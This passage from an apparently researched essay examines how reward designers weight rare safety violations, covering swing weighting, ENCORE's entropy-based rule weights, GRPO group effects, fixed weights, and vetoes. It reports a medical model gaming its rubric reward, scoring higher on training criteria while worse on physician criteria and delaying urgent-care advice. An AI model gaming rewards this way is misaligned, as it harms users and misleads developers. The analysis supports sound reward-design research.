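|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.73% |
| 0.5 | 0.0002% | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | Practically 0 | 75% |

Real training may stop well short of these optimal policies. If violations were no more helpful than other responses, dropping the penalty would leave their rate at 0.1%. But a developer can't tell from the correlation whether violations are more helpful. Average quality may not reveal the problem either. At λ = 0.5, the policy trained on the shortened score would raise even the average full score from about 0 to 1.8 while making violations 50 times as common.

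Experiments with rubrics show that a model can get worse at qualities its reward leaves out. In rubric-based training, a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the training code combines the verdicts into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a weighted sum of such verdicts. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer told the user to call 911 only after more than 2,000 characters. Missing criteria explain only part of the drop, because changing how the reward combined the training criteria recovered some of it.

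### A weight needs a range

Swing weighting, a standard method in decision analysis, sets weights that don't depend on how often an outcome occurs. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards describe it in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). The decision maker imagines an option that is at its worst level on every criterion and picks the criterion they would most like to move to its best level. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. They rate the other swings in proportion, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

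A swing weight is meaningless without the range it covers. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney treats it as a common and serious mistake to ask which objective is more important without giving ranges. If someone says that air pollution is three times as important as cost, we can't tell whether a tiny cut in pollution would justify an enormous expense. PRISM participants answered this kind of question when they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100.

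People don't reliably account for each criterion's range when they assign weights. Fischer's experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared several ways of asking for weights and found that people adjusted their weights to the ranges more when the method presented the ranges more explicitly. Direct ratings of importance were the least sensitive to range, so a developer who asks colleagues to rate safety from 1 to 10 will probably learn little about the penalty they want.

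In the worked function, suppose helpfulness ranges from two standard deviations below average to two above. Moving from worst to best adds 4 points for helpfulness and 5 for safety, so safety has a swing weight of 5/9, or 56%. The violation rate doesn't enter the calculation. If the available responses all fall within one standard deviation of average helpfulness, safety's swing weight rises to 5/7, or 71%, even though the reward function is the same.

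Safety's weight depends just as much on the worst violation included in the range. The earlier reward model deducts 1 point for a mild violation and 9 for a severe one, so safety's weight is 20% if the range ends at mild violations and 69% if it includes severe ones. A developer who sets the range from a dataset with only mild violations will choose too small a weight for severe ones.

Rubric rewards have a similar problem with ranges. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a judge's average score for responses that satisfy a criterion and its average score for those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight times this gap. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gaps averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 9.3. At equal weights, a criterion with a gap one standard deviation above the mean therefore counts about 2.5 times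 as much as one with a gap one standard deviation below.

Equalising the gaps made the rankings worse. The share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Fan and colleagues explain that dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. When a safety score has a small gap, improving the judge may therefore help more than increasing the score's weight.

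### The weight in use and the weight it should have

An attribution analysis can at best estimate how much weight a reward model gives to safety. The designers have to decide how much it should give, and they could start by asking how much more helpful a violating answer would have to be before they preferred it to a safe one. If they say five standard deviations, the penalty in the worked example is already right. If they say eight, it is too small, and if no amount of helpfulness would be enough, they want a veto instead of a penalty.

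A criterion's low weight in use can therefore be a reason to strengthen it. The reward model trained on LMArena choices favoured unsafe answers until Movva and colleagues relabelled 1,000 pairs, and its original preference was not a sound basis for deciding how to treat safety.

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled groups of responses to 1,300 prompts and had a judge check every criterion. The weight people gave a criterion was essentially uncorrelated with the variance of its verdicts. Roughly half of the criteria with the highest weights had no variance, because the responses to the prompt either all passed or all failed. Someone who used variance to decide which criteria to keep would have discarded many that people considered most important.

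### ENCORE: more weight for rules with predictable ratings

Li and colleagues propose weighting safety rules by the entropy of their ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the possible values:

entropy = −Σ (share of responses with a rating) × ln(share of responses with that rating)

Entropy is zero when every response gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Their method, ENCORE, gives rule k the weight

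exp(−entropy of rule k / τ) / Σ exp(−entropy of rule j / τ)

The sum in the denominator covers all the rules, and τ, set to 2 by default, controls how strongly the method favours low entropy.

ENCORE's evidence comes from 70,000 pairs of responses in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. With help from GPT-4, Li and colleagues chose ten rules from a pool of 100, covering subjects such as privacy, discrimination and cybercrime. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated every response on each rule from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculated how accurately each rule's ratings identified the response that people had preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between the entropy of a rule's ratings and their accuracy was −0.84 in HH-RLHF, −0.96 in PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 in the combined data. A smaller rating model and a longer list of 20 rules gave similar results.

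They also trained a reward model with one output head per rule and tested it on the safety tasks in RewardBench. Its accuracy was 88.5% with ENCORE's weights, 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with weights from a trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one small task, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The results for a second base model are hard to interpret because its five task scores are identical to those the paper reports for a different experiment, but the average differs.

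ENCORE gives a rarely broken rule more weight than a commonly broken one, the opposite of a variance share. A yes-or-no rule that 0.1% of responses break has an entropy of about 0.008, compared with 0.693, the maximum for two ratings, for a rule that half of them break. With τ at 2, the rare rule gets 1.41 times the weight of the common one, while at equal coefficients its variance share would be about 250 times smaller. When ratings run from 0 to 1, a rule's weight is also the difference in reward between the worst and best ratings, so ENCORE preserves the penalty for a rare violation. However, the larger weight is not evidence that the rule is reliable.

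### Reliable or merely rare?

Entropy depends only on how often each rating occurs. Shuffling a rule's ratings among the responses would leave its entropy unchanged but reduce its accuracy to chance. The table compares five yes-or-no labellers of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of responses. The last column gives the ENCORE weight relative to that of a rule that half the responses break.

| Labeller | Flags that are correct | Entropy | Relative weight |
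|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0.0079 | 1.409 |
| Catches all violations, flags 1% of safe responses | 9.1% | 0.0605 | 1.372 |
| Misses half of the violations | 100% | 0.0043 | 1.411 |
| Flags a random 0.1% of responses | 0.1% | 0.0079 | 1.409 |
| Never flags anything | No flags | 0 | 1.414 |

The labeller that never flags anything gets the highest weight, and random flags get the same weight as perfect ones. Li and colleagues thought constant ratings, the extreme case, were unlikely with a capable judge, and suggested that they could reflect justified confidence that every response satisfies the rule. That may be true, but the judge would also give constant ratings if it missed every violation.

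The correlation of −0.96 between entropy and accuracy may not hold for rules that are rarely broken. Li and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. If they used this definition for single rules, a rule that 0.1% of responses break could be right in at most about 0.2% of pairs, assuming independent responses. Its entropy and accuracy would both be very low, whereas the reported pattern links low entropy to high accuracy. Scores on the ten rules probably varied much more than that, especially in PKU-SafeRLHF, where violations are common.

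The wording of a rule may also affect both figures. Li and colleagues single out the rule that a response "should condemn violence" for its high entropy. Most answers have no reason to mention violence, so the judge may have had no clear basis for rating them. A rule that forbids encouraging violence would be easier to apply.

Li and colleagues support their method with a theorem about training the weights on people's choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair changes a rule's weight in proportion to the difference between the rule's ratings of the two responses. If a rule doesn't tend to rate the preferred response higher, these changes average out to about zero, and a weight that starts near zero stays there. The argument is sound for uninformative rules. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the AAAI conference, adds that noise in a partly informative rule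 also makes these changes smaller, and calls entropy a "smooth proxy for informativeness".

A rule with maximum entropy can still be informative, although the theorem assumes otherwise. Suppose every pair contains one violation and people always choose the safe response. A perfect yes-or-no rule then has maximum entropy and is right every time. High weights for rules with very low entropy are also hard to justify. If a rule's ratings are constant, its weight receives no gradient, so training would leave that weight near zero, whereas ENCORE makes it the largest. If only 0.1% of responses break a rule, few pairs differ on it, so the initial gradient is about 250 times smaller than for an equally accurate rule that half of responses break.

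An analyst can separate reliability from rarity by measuring accuracy only on pairs whose ratings differ and reporting the number of those pairs. In the worked function, the perfect labeller would score about 99% and the random one about 50%. Comparing rules with similar violation rates would show whether entropy predicts accuracy when rarity is held fixed. If very few pairs differ, the analyst needs a sample enriched with such pairs.

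### Weights and vetoes in rubric-based training

Most recent rubric methods use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one for scoring above the group's average. If every response in the group passes a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and cancels out, whatever its weight. *RuACT* (2026) found that this happened for 35.7% of the criteria checked during one medical training run, and that every response failed another 25.2%. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed raised the average benchmark score only from 56.5 to 57.3.

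At a violation rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses would contain a violation. Doubling the safety weight would change nothing in the other 99.2%. Adding prompts that provoke violations would probably have more effect.

#### Fixed weights

With fixed weights, a response can offset a serious failure with easy points elsewhere. Before training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how edits to 300 medical answers changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. That drop was no larger than the change from a paraphrase with the same meaning, which was about one point.

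The paper's remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit from one group can still offset credit lost in another, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

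Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted chat criteria into five dimensions, including safety. As the total reward rose during training, some dimensions with little weight stagnated or declined. Weighting the dimensions equally lowered the average win rate late in training by 2.65 points compared with the original reward, but raised it by 5.05 points when they first standardised each dimension within the group of responses.

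Standardising a criterion's scores within a group of responses widens the gap between passing and failing when violations are rare. If one response in eight breaks a yes-or-no rule, it gets a standardised score of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, a gap of 3.0. If four break it, the gap is only 2. By contrast, a standardised regression coefficient shrinks when violations are rare. The developer still has to check that the designers want equal weights.

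Fixed weights can work well when the training data contain many violations. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained language models that use external tools on 2,353 tasks, 2,000 of them harmful. It scored four dimensions (tool use, tool inputs, the final answer and helpfulness) with fixed weights that differed for harmful, sensitive and harmless tasks, and it penalized a whole dimension when the model broke certain strict criteria. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward, while the tool-use score fell from 83.7 to 79.5. The risk score of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, fell less, from 37.1% to 28.2%.

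#### Prompt-specific weights

Tyagi and colleagues vary each criterion's weight by prompt and stage of training. Criteria on which the current responses differ get more weight, and those that all responses pass or fail get less. The adjusted weight stays between 0.67 and 1.5 times the human weight, and each category of criteria keeps its share of the total. Their method did best in 24 of 30 comparisons with other rewards and the untrained models. Qwen3-4B scored 32.7% on medical questions with this method and 29.6% with fixed weights.

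This adjustment suits criteria the model is still learning, but it could weaken protection against rare violations. If no response to a prompt breaks a safety rule, the rule's factor can drift down to 0.67. The penalty for the first violation would then be up to a third smaller than the designers intended, before the rescaling within the category. A developer could exempt safety rules from the adjustment.

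*MetaRubric* (2026) starts with weights based on severity, giving the highest to contraindications (things a response must not do), then shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the model still fails. It pools criteria that play the same role because failures on any single criterion are too rare to guide that criterion's weight. Pooling makes the adjustment more stable, but a rare, severe failure could go unnoticed in a pool where the model usually does well.

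#### Vetoes

In *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, failing one safety-critical criterion sets the reward to zero. Models often met 10 of 11 criteria and scored 0, where an equally weighted average would have given them 0.91. The rubric assigns safety a weight of 0.20, but the reward doesn't use the weights, because they would let success on other criteria offset a safety failure, which the zero-reward rule is meant to prevent.

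*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for questions about images. The reward is zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The full method beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) cancels the credit for an answer that falls into a listed pitfall, such as describing something that isn't in the image. Its average score was 68.04, compared with 66.25 for answer-only training. Both methods changed several things at once, so these gains don't show how much the vetoes contributed.

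Vetoes give zero reward to safe responses that are wrongly flagged. If 0.1% of responses are real violations, the earlier labeller, which wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, would veto about ten safe responses for every real violation. With 11 such criteria and independent errors, about 10% of safe responses would score zero. A veto also gives mild and severe violations the same reward, and if every response in a group gets zero, the policy learns nothing from that group.

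A veto that sets the reward to zero also doesn't stop a policy from risking violations. Suppose a cautious style of answer always earns 0.6, while a bolder one earns 0.9 but triggers the veto a fifth of the time. The bolder style averages 0.72, so training favours it. In this case, a negative reward for violations would fix the problem if it were below −0.6.

These experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't show which approach is best for a rare safety violation. A veto with a negative reward seems better for severe violations that a judge can identify reliably. A large fixed penalty is safer for vaguer or milder ones because a false flag does less damage.

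### Evidence for each decision

| Decision | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Drop safety from the reward used in training | An equivalence test for each important kind of violation, plus trial training runs with and without the criterion that show no rise in violations on hostile prompts |
| Drop safety from a reward that only ranks finished drafts | Violation rates among the top-ranked drafts, with and without the criterion, on the prompts the system will receive |
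| Merge two safety scores | Close agreement on the responses that either score flags, since agreement on safe responses says little |
| Raise the safety weight | A penalty per violation below the one the designers want, a low false-positive rate, and enough training groups in which responses differ on safety |
| Lower the safety weight | A penalty above the one the designers want, or harmless responses losing reward, with violation rates checked after a trial run |
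| Weight rules by entropy | Accuracy on pairs with different ratings, compared between rules with similar violation rates |
| Let weights vary by prompt | The penalty for each kind of prompt and violation, and a lower limit that keeps rare violations costly |
| Add a veto | A decision by the designers that no gain in helpfulness can justify the violation, and a false-positive rate well below the violation rate |
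| Replace the safety judge | Missed violations and false flags on separate sets of confirmed violations and safe responses |
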